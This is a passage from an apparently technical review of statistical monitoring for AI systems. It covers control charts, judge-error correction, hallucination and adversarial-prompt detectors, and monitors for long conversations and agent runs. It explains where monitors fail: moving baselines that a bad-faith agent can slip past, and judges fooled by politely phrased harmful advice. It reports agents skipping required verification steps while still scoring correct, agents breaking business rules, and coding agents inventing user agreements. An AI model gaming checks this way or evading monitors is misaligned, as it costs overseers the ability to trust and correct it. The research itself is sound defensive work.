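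However, a benchmark may be too small to show whether any checker is good enough. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can predict from the early, innocent-looking steps of an agent run whether the agent will later act unethically. Its adjusted results assume a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests from users, described in the paper as only a proxy for misbehaviour by models. A monitor had to miss at most 25% of the unethical runs, and at least 70% of its flags had to be correct. None of the seven monitors compared met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical runs, but 35% of its flags would be correct.

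GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical runs, and all of its flags were correct. If the benchmark included 500 ethical runs, half its total, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. At that rate, at least 91% of flags would be correct if 8% of runs were unethical, but as few as 1% might be correct if only 1 in 10,000 were.

Whether a low share of true alarms is acceptable depends on the consequences of each alarm. The shop would get about 50 alarms a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the review takes under two hours a day and finds a harmful answer roughly every other day. That may be a reasonable use of time to find leaked addresses. If the monitor instead blocks every answer it flags, 111 customers lose a good answer for each harmful one it stops, which is much harder to justify.

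A second check of the flagged answers also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the ratio of 90 applies twice, and 45% of the answers flagged by both checks are harmful. The share of harmful answers caught falls from 90% to 81%. But two language models are likely to make errors on the same sentences, so the improvement will probably be smaller in practice.

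Operators can also check only where harm is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large transfers of money. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are justified, but if 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are. At the lower attack rate, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the justified share to 47.4%. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of base rates, since operators rarely know the true one.

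False alarms also hide changes in the stream as a whole. If the shop's rate of harmful answers doubled to 2 in 10,000, the expected number of alarms would rise from 50.4 a day to 50.9. The daily count has a standard deviation of about seven, so no chart of daily alarms would detect the change quickly. A test at the 5% level with 80% power would need about 7.8 million answers, more than four years of traffic.

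### Baselines that move

Operators of systems that learn can keep a fixed baseline or update it continually, and Helm and colleagues show that both choices have drawbacks. In their simulation, a chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms because a group of agents was learning new facts. A moving baseline removes most of those alarms, but it eventually treats a lasting change as normal.

A chart with a moving baseline computes the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ of the last $w$ scores. It raises an alarm when the new score $S_t$ satisfies

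$$|S_t - m_t| > k s_t.$$

The lemma assumes that the scores are independent and identically distributed until time $t^*$, and that every score from then on is higher or lower by the same amount $\delta$. Under these assumptions, the probability of an alarm is exactly the false alarm rate from time $t^* + w$ onwards.

Once the window contains only shifted scores, the shift adds $\delta$ to both $S_t$ and $m_t$, so it cancels in their difference, and it doesn't affect $s_t$. The chart's statistic therefore has the same distribution as before the change.

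For example, suppose the bank resets the limits of its refusal chart each day using the previous 30 days. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 6%, the chance of an upper alarm in the next 30 days is roughly 30%, using the normal approximation. With a fixed baseline, it is 57%. After those 30 days, the fixed chart still has the same daily chance of an alarm, but the moving chart's baseline has risen to about 6%.

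A CUSUM on a moving baseline has the same problem. It may keep the evidence it accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but the shift adds no more evidence after that.

The simulation had five agents, each a language model (GPT-4o mini) with a memory of questions and answers. They shared 50 questions. Forty had fixed answers, and ten, such as questions about the weather, had answers that changed occasionally. At each step, agents asked one another five questions and stored the replies. The monitored score summarised how the whole group's answers differed from one time to another.

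Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, so learning was necessary. The fixed chart took its limits from steps 100 to 300. The moving chart used the last 200 steps and stayed mostly within its limits.

Helm and colleagues also made one agent start replacing most of its answers with a set phrase. When the change was abrupt, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply before partly recovering. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each of several conditions, but replaced the language model with a simple rule for retrieving answers, because running the model hundreds of times would have cost too much. In the runs they compared, the rule gave nearly the same accuracy as the model.

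The paper proves, under further assumptions, that a moving baseline can't guarantee detection of every harmful change by an agent acting in bad faith. It also conjectures that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every such agent. The independence assumption doesn't hold even in the paper's own simulation, though the authors expect the results to extend to some forms of dependence. The lemma also requires a pure shift, so a change in the spread of the scores could remain detectable. The simulation computed its score from the complete run, including later steps that an operator monitoring a live system would not yet have.

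The paper's partial remedy is to run more than one chart. An operator could combine a moving chart for sudden changes with a fixed one for the total change since launch, and have staff review the fixed baseline before resetting it. Another option is to choose a score that legitimate learning doesn't affect. In the simulation, accuracy on the 40 questions with fixed answers would have been such a score. The shop could chart how often the agent's refunds match the order records, even if its wording changes. This second option works only for the parts of the job where somebody knows the right answer.

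### The guarantee covers the score

All the guarantees concern a score while the operator is recording it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that passing an assessment does not by itself constrain how a system behaves after observation ends. Even during observation, the score may be a poor measure of harm.

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If they recognise only a share $s$, they record any given answer as harmful with probability $ps$, and the bound becomes $3/(ns)$. With $s = 0.8$, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 375,000 apparently clean answers instead of 300,000. For a harm that nobody looks for, $s$ is zero and there is no bound. When researchers claim that a drug trial found no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises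 readers to ask how thoroughly they looked.

A language-model judge makes errors in both directions. If it catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a true rate $\theta$ produces a recorded rate of

$$r = f + (s - f)\theta.$$

The bank's judge has $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$. A harmful rate of 1% appears as 2.78%, and an assistant that never produces a harmful answer appears to have a rate of 2%, which would break the 1% policy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against reporting the judge's raw figure for this reason. The remedy is to estimate $s$ and $f$ on examples that people have also labelled, then solve the equation for $\theta$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few human labels with many from a judge.

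*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above a limit, so rejecting it certifies the model as safe enough. The test uses the equation above to convert the limit into a recorded rate, then lowers that rate to allow for chance variation in the judge's labels and for errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also had more power than a test on the human labels alone.

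The method works much less well when failures are rare. Suppose the bank estimates its judge's error rates from 400 labelled answers of an older assistant, four of them harmful. The standard error of $f$ is then about 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.78-point difference in recorded rates between an assistant at the 1% limit and one that is never harmful. With 10,000 judged answers from a new assistant that is never harmful, the formula of Feng and colleagues gives a 27% chance of certifying it at 1%. More judged answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels. If the reviewers instead read 299 of the new assistant's answers and found none harmful, that alone would be enough to certify it.

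The same judge is useful when failures are common. If a model fails 20% of the time and the limit is 25%, the judge meets the paper's condition for improving power. The authors warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, and four harmful examples are too few to rely on it.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the labelled ones. If an update teaches the assistant to phrase bad advice more politely, $s$ may fall without anyone noticing until people label new examples. Feng and colleagues also point out that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. If the bank's reviewers don't regard an unsuitable loan recommendation as harmful, the test may certify an assistant that makes such recommendations every day.

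## Experiments on single responses and conversations

A control chart can also monitor a single answer, with a score for each token, or a single conversation, with a score for each turn. It might then stop a bad answer before it is finished. But an answer may have only a hundred tokens, and most conversations have fewer turns than that, which leaves few scores for setting a baseline or accumulating evidence.

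### The start of a false passage

Itkin treats the start of a hallucination as a change point, where a hallucination is a passage that the source documents don't support. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which people marked such passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 have at least one marked passage. Each token has 33 measurements, including text statistics, the generating model's log-probabilities and the output of a model that checks for contradictions. After a hallucinated token, the next token is also hallucinated 91% of the time, so a hallucination lasts about 11 tokens on average.

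Itkin estimates that the measurements carry about 3.5 nats of evidence per false token (a nat is the unit of evidence for natural logarithms). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a shortest possible delay of $\ln 100 / 3.5$, or 1.3 tokens. A different estimator gives 1.6. The formula is rough for such frequent false alarms, but no detector came anywhere near it:

| Detector, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the passage | Share caught |
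|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming normal distributions | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Logistic regression, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed limit | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The last row shows the learned CUSUM. A recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a running memory, estimates the odds that each token is false, and the logarithm of those odds replaces the log-likelihood ratio. Of the 19 tokens it gains over logistic regression, Itkin attributes 12.9 to a better score for each token and 4.5 to adding up evidence, while the rest is within the noise.

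The delays in the table exclude missed passages, which makes a monitor that catches only the easy ones look better than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is long here, since about two thirds of false passages would already be over by then.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a high rate. The answers average about 126 tokens, so a faultless answer would get more than one false alarm on average. To flag only 1% of faultless answers, a monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. By the formula, lowering the rate this far would double the delay.

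*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), which also uses RAGTruth, found that the first token of a false passage is far easier to detect than the rest. Itkin reports an AUC near 0.8 for first tokens and near 0.5, no better than chance, for later ones. A plausible reason is that a model inventing a surname may assign similar probabilities to many beginnings, but once it has written "Kowal", the ending "ski" is almost certain. The analysis used a simplified detection setup and pooled all kinds of hallucination, so the pattern may differ between an invented name and a misread table.

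This finding weakens the case for CUSUM, which works best when a change persists. If only the first token stands out, later tokens add little evidence, and a monitor that misses the first token has few chances to detect the change afterward. The finding is consistent with Itkin's result that accumulation contributed much less than the score itself.

The learned score uses only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats of evidence in the measurements, and rescaling it can't change that. Itkin also tried to improve the score by generating each answer five more times and checking for contradictions. This added 0.8 nats of evidence, but the trained detector got no better. One reason may be that false tokens differ from true ones more in the spread of their measurements than in the average, while this CUSUM adds up shifts in the average.

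Measurements from inside the model might help. MATS, a research training programme, describes a project in which simple linear classifiers flagged invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote, with an AUC of 0.90 in one comparison. AUC doesn't measure how soon the classifiers would raise an alarm.

### Machine-optimised text in a prompt

Attackers can add machine-optimised text to a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for the point where such text begins. They chart the model's entropy at each token of the user's message, before the model replies.

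The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede every message. It uses the prompt's median entropy as the centre and a scaled median deviation as the spread. It then standardises each entropy value in the user's message and adds the result to a CUSUM with an allowance of zero.

The test set had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. The harmless prompts matched the more fluent attacks in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, so perplexity over the whole prompt separated attacks from harmless prompts about as well as chance (AUC between 0.46 and 0.51). A stronger baseline scored each prompt by the highest average surprise in any short window of tokens.

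The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that are correct. Flagging every prompt in this balanced set would score 0.67. The entropy CUSUM scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best window for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The CUSUM's advantage was 0.08 on the smaller Llama 2 model and close to zero on the smaller Vicuna model, where the window had the higher AUC.

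Accumulation helped much more here than with hallucinations. On the smaller Llama 2 model, an entropy limit on single tokens had an F1 of 0.70, and the entropy CUSUM had an F1 of 0.82. When both methods used token log-probabilities instead of entropy, the CUSUM raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. The added text continues to the end of the prompt, so the CUSUM has a lasting change to detect.

For each model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold that maximised F1 rather than one that met a set false alarm rate. They claim no guarantee, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend on one another. On the smaller Llama 2 model, a fifth of the flagged prompts were harmless. Together with the F1, this implies that the detector flagged about 22% of all harmless prompts. On a separate set of 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged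 29% of the harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of flags would be correct.

The zero allowance also calls for caution because the running total for a harmless prompt then has no tendency to fall, so a long harmless prompt can reach the threshold by chance. An allowance of 0.5 would counteract this, but it reduced F1 on both Vicuna models below that of the windows.

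In another test, the researchers chose the threshold without one kind of attack and then tested on that kind. Average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the scores of the best windows. Much of the fall comes from the mix of prompts rather than a failure to generalise, because each kind had only 100 to 312 attacks and harmless prompts made up most of the test. With 200 attacks and all 1,012 harmless prompts, the error rates on the smaller Llama 2 model would give an F1 of about 0.57 even if the new attacks were no harder to catch.

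The entropy CUSUM is more promising as a first filter for LLaMA Guard, a guardrail classifier that needs a second model call for every prompt. On 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, the filter cut calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42%. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, while F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.82. The researchers chose the threshold using results on the same prompts, so results on new prompts will probably be somewhat worse. False alarms do little harm because LLaMA Guard makes the final decision.

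### Conversations that fail from the start

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track a budget, a stock of goods, laboratory containers or project milestones. Each turn contained new events and one question, and a program computed the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 conversations. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 of them and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18, so that the monitors had a known change to detect.

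When the models received the full conversation, including their own earlier replies, accuracy fell from about 0.6 at the start to roughly 0.1 from turn 21 onwards, even where the questions never became harder. When they instead received a short, correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.65 and 0.71.

An operator normally has no correct answers to compare with, so Şenol also tested scores computed from the replies alone. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over the full conversation, but the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A coherence score, which measures how rarely successive steps of reasoning contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong stock level can reason from it without contradicting itself and give the same wrong answer each time.

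Şenol set each alarm threshold at the most sensitive value that gave false alarms in at most 5% of the constant-difficulty conversations. With the full history, even those conversations collapsed. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit, and monitoring the other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns. Şenol attributes this to the decline starting at the first turn, before a monitor can record a baseline, and occurring even in the conversations meant to define normal behaviour.

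The summaries removed this collapse and left only the scheduled changes. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns caught 6 of 18 changing conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A limit on coherence caught more. For Llama, it raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changing conversations (61%) and 6 of the 12 constant ones (50%), a difference that could easily be chance. For Gemma, it did distinguish the two kinds, with alarms in 16 of the 18 changing conversations and 3 of the 12 constant ones.

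Part of the failure came from the monitor's design. The first scheduled change came at turn 34, but the monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 because it needed 20 turns to fill its window and then skipped the next 20 values. In a later audit, Şenol applied a CUSUM to single turns, with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline and thresholds again set on GPT-4o-mini.

| Changing conversations caught within 33 turns | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
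|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original CUSUM | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Accuracy, fixed baseline | 14 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Coherence, original limit | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Coherence, fixed baseline | 5 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The audit shows that accuracy contained a detectable signal that the original monitor mostly missed. The threshold still transferred poorly, giving no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini's 12 constant conversations but three on Llama's. Coherence, the score an operator could compute in practice, detected fewer than half of the changes. When both scores raised an alarm, the coherence alarm typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm for Llama and ten turns after it for Gemma.

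A baseline of 30 turns is short enough to cause such false alarms by itself, because its average has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores and the bank's CUSUM settings, an error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the average time to a false alarm from 931 turns to about 220. The chance of a false alarm in the remaining 70 turns rises from about 7% to 27%.

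The audit doesn't help with the collapse under full history, because the collapse happens within the first 30 turns. A monitor that takes its baseline from those turns would treat the failure as normal behaviour, much as one with a moving baseline eventually does.

Stronger models than these were available, and the tasks all had exact answers. Şenol could not include the stronger Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so newer models may not collapse as early. One of the five kinds of detector never raised an alarm because its code left out a term. Correcting the code didn't change the conclusions, but an operator should check that a silent monitor can raise an alarm.

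### Prompts compared with anchor sentences

Coding agents sometimes forget a user's instructions during a long session, or claim that the user agreed to something they never discussed. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) calls this persona drift and presents a tool meant to detect it without access to the model's internals. The tool compares each user prompt with 25 anchor sentences that describe good working habits and 35 that describe known mistakes. It takes a weighted average of the three highest cosine similarities in each group, then subtracts the average for mistakes from the average for good habits. A result below −0.032 raises an alert, as does a close match with any single mistake.

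Wang calibrated these thresholds on 100 invented prompts, half of them in line with good habits and half not. The first anchors were abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and they had an AUC of 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks raised it to 0.79, and a multilingual embedding model raised it to 0.84. Generic anchors with an embedding model reached 0.75. The increase from 0.51 to 0.79 is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain, since even a random score had an AUC of 0.44 on these prompts.

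Wang examined the prompts that the tool had misclassified, added ten anchors based on them, and tested again on the same 100 prompts. As Wang acknowledges, the final AUC of 0.92 is therefore not an estimate of performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang also claims an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test contains no result, only a note that the numbers will follow.

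Invented prompts cannot be used to measure the false alarm rate in real sessions. Wang found that automatic system messages, which reach the tool through the same channel as the user's prompts, had caused many false alerts. Wang estimates that filtering out these messages removed about 80% of the false alerts.

A more basic problem is that the tool scores the user's prompts, while persona drift is a change in the agent's behaviour. If an agent stops following an instruction while the user keeps sending sensible prompts, the score doesn't change. The tool may still be useful as a reminder to the agent. Wang added the alerts to risky prompts for six models and had a seventh model grade the replies. The average grade rose by 0.01, which is well within chance. Of the four behaviours graded, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly (p-value about 0.03), and with four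 tests, that could also be chance.

### Enough evidence and a clean baseline

Lorden's formula helps explain why some of these monitors worked and others didn't. A CUSUM needs roughly $\ln \gamma$ nats of evidence to raise an alarm, where $\gamma$ is the average number of observations between false alarms. The available evidence is the evidence per observation times the number of observations the change affects.

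An average false passage contains 11 tokens, each providing 0.78 nats of evidence, for a total of 8.4 nats. Flagging only 1% of faultless answers requires about 9.2 nats, so the average passage is too short to provide enough evidence. In practice there is even less evidence, because the scores of neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated.

For conversations of 100 turns, a 5% false alarm rate per conversation is about one false alarm in 2,000 turns, so an alarm requires about 7.6 nats of evidence (ln 2,000). If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, each turn provides 0.105 nats, and an alarm takes about 73 turns. If accuracy drops to 30%, an alarm takes 13 turns. Şenol found the same pattern in simulations. Within 33 turns, a monitor of one conversation reliably detected only drops of about 0.5, whereas the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3.

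Pooling conversations provides more evidence per turn. Şenol derives the smallest drop $\delta$ that a limit on average accuracy can detect with probability $\beta$, given a false alarm probability $\alpha$ for one look:

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sigma_0 + z_\beta\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations, $W$ is the number of turns in the window, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the drop, and $z_q$ is the $q$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 80% accuracy before the drop, a window of 20 turns, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the limit is 0.24 for one conversation and 0.10 for six.

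When Şenol pooled the real conversations in groups of six, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. One of the four constant groups gave a false alarm. Each model had only two constant groups, and even if neither gave an alarm, that would be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

Pooling past conversations reduces noise in the baseline, but it doesn't correct for failures they share. If they had all collapsed by turn 20, their average at turn 50 would be a baseline for a collapsed model. The entropy CUSUM avoids this because its baseline comes from the operator's instructions, which an attacker's message can't alter. For conversations, Şenol suggests asking the model the same question again without the history and comparing the two answers, but hasn't yet tested this.

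More data and a clean baseline are not enough if the fault barely changes the score. Accuracy responded best, but calculating it requires the correct answers. For budgets and stock levels, an operator could get these from a verified record kept outside the conversation. Putting that record into the prompt would probably be more useful than using it to monitor accuracy, since the summaries in Şenol's experiment raised accuracy late in the conversation from about 0.1 to about 0.7.

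## Experiments on agents carrying out tasks

When the shop's agent handles a refund, it looks up the order, checks the payment, works out the amount and sends the money. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong order number makes the later steps wrong too. One refund may take four steps and the next 15, and nobody knows the number in advance. A monitor for agent runs therefore has to handle strongly dependent scores and runs of different lengths.

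The result of a run is often easy to check afterwards, for example by confirming that the right customer received the right amount. Researchers can label past runs as successes or failures and use them to calibrate a monitor for runs still in progress.

### Right answers from skipped procedures

One weakness of these labels is that an agent can reach the right result without doing the prescribed work. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four open-weight models business tasks from SOP-Bench, a benchmark in which every task has a written procedure, simulated tools and a known answer. The worst case was a set of 90 "know your business" tasks, which check business customers. The models did these tasks once with the whole procedure in the prompt and once with a server that released one instruction at a time.

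| Model | Correct, whole procedure in prompt | Of these, procedure mostly skipped | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, procedure mostly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters say in their introduction that the models produced these 31% to 49% of correct answers without running a single prescribed verification tool. But their measure counts every run that called fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these runs may have used one or two. It also ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and whether the model used the results. Across the 12 domains in the main analysis, correct answers of this kind made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs.

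Releasing the steps one at a time nearly ended the skipping, but every model also gave fewer correct answers. DeepSeek gave 38 fewer, about as many as it had reached by skipping steps. A correct guess earns full marks on a benchmark, but it does not meet a bank's obligation to verify a customer.

Schabert and Peters excluded another domain, warehouse inspection, because its barcode tool disagreed with the official answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% there with the whole procedure in the prompt and 45% when it had to follow the steps. With the procedure in the prompt, it used the barcode result from the task's input data instead of the faulty tool.

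Agents sometimes break rules even when they succeed. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 265 successful runs of retail agents against five rules, such as making only the changes that an order's current status permits, and found violations in 21 (8%).

Shortcuts like these affect calibration. If an operator defines normal behaviour by runs with a correct result, almost half of Kimi's normal runs on the business checks would have skipped most of the procedure. A monitor calibrated on them would be unlikely to flag similar runs. A simple separate check that the agent called the required tools addresses this problem directly.

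### Turning a verifier's scores into a test

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier that scores the run so far after every step. The verifier can be any model, and e-valuator uses only its scores $S_1, S_2, \dots$. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct result. After step $t$, the test statistic is the density ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

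where $p_0$ describes the scores of failed runs and $p_1$ those of successful ones. A ratio of 6 means that the scores so far are six times as likely in a run that will fail. Because the ratio uses the whole sequence, it allows for dependence between steps. A score of 0.5 may be a bad sign after a 0.9 and a good one after a 0.2.

If both distributions were known, $M_t$ would be an e-process like the bank's likelihood ratio, and an alarm at $1/\alpha$ would limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio. Bayes' theorem turns this into an ordinary classification problem:

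$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid S_1, \dots, S_t)}{P(\text{success} \mid S_1, \dots, S_t)} \times \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose 60% of an agent's runs succeed, and after four steps a classifier estimates a 20% chance of success. The ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. The second factor removes the effect of the overall failure rate, so the ratio reflects only the evidence from this run.

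Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier, usually a logistic regression, for each step, using past runs that reached that step. So if long runs fail more often than short ones, reaching step 12 is itself treated as evidence of failure.

An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so the threshold of $1/\alpha$ loses its guarantee. E-valuator instead sets its threshold from calibration data. It records the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each successful run not used to train the classifiers, so each run contributes one number, regardless of its length or how its steps depend on each other. Schirmer and colleagues used the worst score in each answer in the same way.

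With the $n$ maxima in ascending order, the threshold is the $k$-th of them, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$P(\text{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta.$$

The false alarm rate per successful run is then at most $\alpha$, with confidence $1-\delta$. This holds if the runs are independent and the calibration runs come from the same distribution as the new ones.

### How many successful runs calibration needs

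The highest threshold the calibration data can supply is the largest of the $n$ maxima. Even this is too low if all $n$ maxima happen to lie below the level that a share $\alpha$ of successful runs exceeds. That happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, which must be at most $\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% false alarm rate at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 successful runs. For a 1% rate it is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 runs, the same number as for a single-output monitor with that target. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

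Only successful runs count towards these numbers, and Sadhuka and colleagues used half of their calibration data to train the classifiers. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore need about 200 labelled runs for the 5% target and about 1,000 for the 1% target.

Stopping at the minimum of 59 successful runs is also inefficient. The threshold is then the largest maximum, and the false alarm rate averages one in 60, or 1.7%. That is only a third of the allowed rate, so the monitor loses power. The operator needs 93 runs to lower the threshold to the second-largest maximum.

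In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues wanted the average false alarm rate to stay within the target, including cases with an unlucky calibration set. They set $\alpha$ to nine tenths of the target and $\delta$ to the remaining tenth. By the formula, this requires 116 successful runs for a target of 5% and 765 for a target of 1%.

### Power, false alarms and tokens

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six data sets of mathematics problems and knowledge questions. Most of the verifiers were weak, as measured by AUC averaged over steps.

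| Agent | Data sets | Verifier | Verifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviary, which calls tools | GSM8K, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku 3.5, prompted for a probability of success | 0.60, 0.65 |
| OctoTools, which calls tools | MedQA | Claude Haiku 3.5, prompted for a probability of success | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning in steps | MATH, AIME, MMLU-Pro | a model trained to grade reasoning steps | 0.69, 0.62, 0.59 |

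The E-valuator experiments used a fifth of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. E-valuator kept the average false alarm rate within the target on all six data sets. Random splits make the calibration and test runs alike, so the experiments confirm that the procedure works as the theory predicts but don't test what happens after the agent or its tasks change.

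A variant that kept the limit of $1/\alpha$ but used a lower, random limit at the last step exceeded its target on four of the six data sets. Errors in the estimated ratio are therefore large enough to matter, which justifies using labelled runs to calibrate the threshold.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, a target of 40% gave a power of 78% and a false alarm rate of 31%. The raw verifier score caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. A plain threshold on that score, calibrated the same way, had a power of 36%. Schirmer and colleagues also compared the two approaches, as the next section describes.

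A false alarm rate of 31% is far too high if a person has to respond to every alarm. It might suit an operator who wants to save tokens by ending runs early when they are likely to fail. On MATH, at a target rate of 30%, e-valuator ended failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

The saving in tokens was modest. In one setting on MATH, early stopping cut token use by 16%, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of its original value. Skipping 16% of the questions at random would save about as many tokens and keep 84% of the accuracy. In Sadhuka and colleagues' best case, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens, a more useful margin over random skipping. The verifiers without e-valuator did worse than random skipping on MATH, since they needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy.

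Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step. A run has had little chance to make mistakes by then, so the early scores may partly reflect how hard the question is.

### Surprise compared with healthy runs

Labelled failures are scarce for a new agent. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted a monitor to successful runs alone. At each step, the monitor uses three channels: an embedding of the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool called and any error.

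A small recurrent network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements. Most of its connections are random and fixed, so fitting takes under two seconds. A channel's surprise is the largest squared prediction error among its measurements, in units of the usual error, averaged over several such networks. The monitor keeps a CUSUM of the standardised surprise for each of the three channels and raises an alarm when the largest CUSUM passes a threshold. Separate CUSUMs matter because a change in the four uncertainty measurements would almost vanish in an average over all 43. As in e-valuator, the threshold comes from the maxima of healthy runs, but here it is a percentile without a confidence statement.

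Dubey recorded 2,823 runs with four models, three of them small enough to run locally, and deliberately introduced failures into many of them. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 5% per run, detection varied widely between data sets:

| Introduced failure | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same action | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five data sets |
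| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in what the agent does than errors in what it reads. Adding nine measurements of the tools' results raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. The monitor still cannot detect a wrong but plausible number without an outside source to compare it with.

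In the example runs that Dubey plots, alarms came one step after the failure began. The share of failures detected depended on how much of the run was left. Compared with a Mahalanobis distance with no memory, the CUSUM monitor detected nine percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. The same pattern appeared with false passages and long conversations, where accumulating evidence helped only if the fault lasted.

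Real failed runs often end too soon after the error for the monitor to detect it. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error. The monitor had an AUC of 0.745 there, but at its 5% threshold it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging runs at random.

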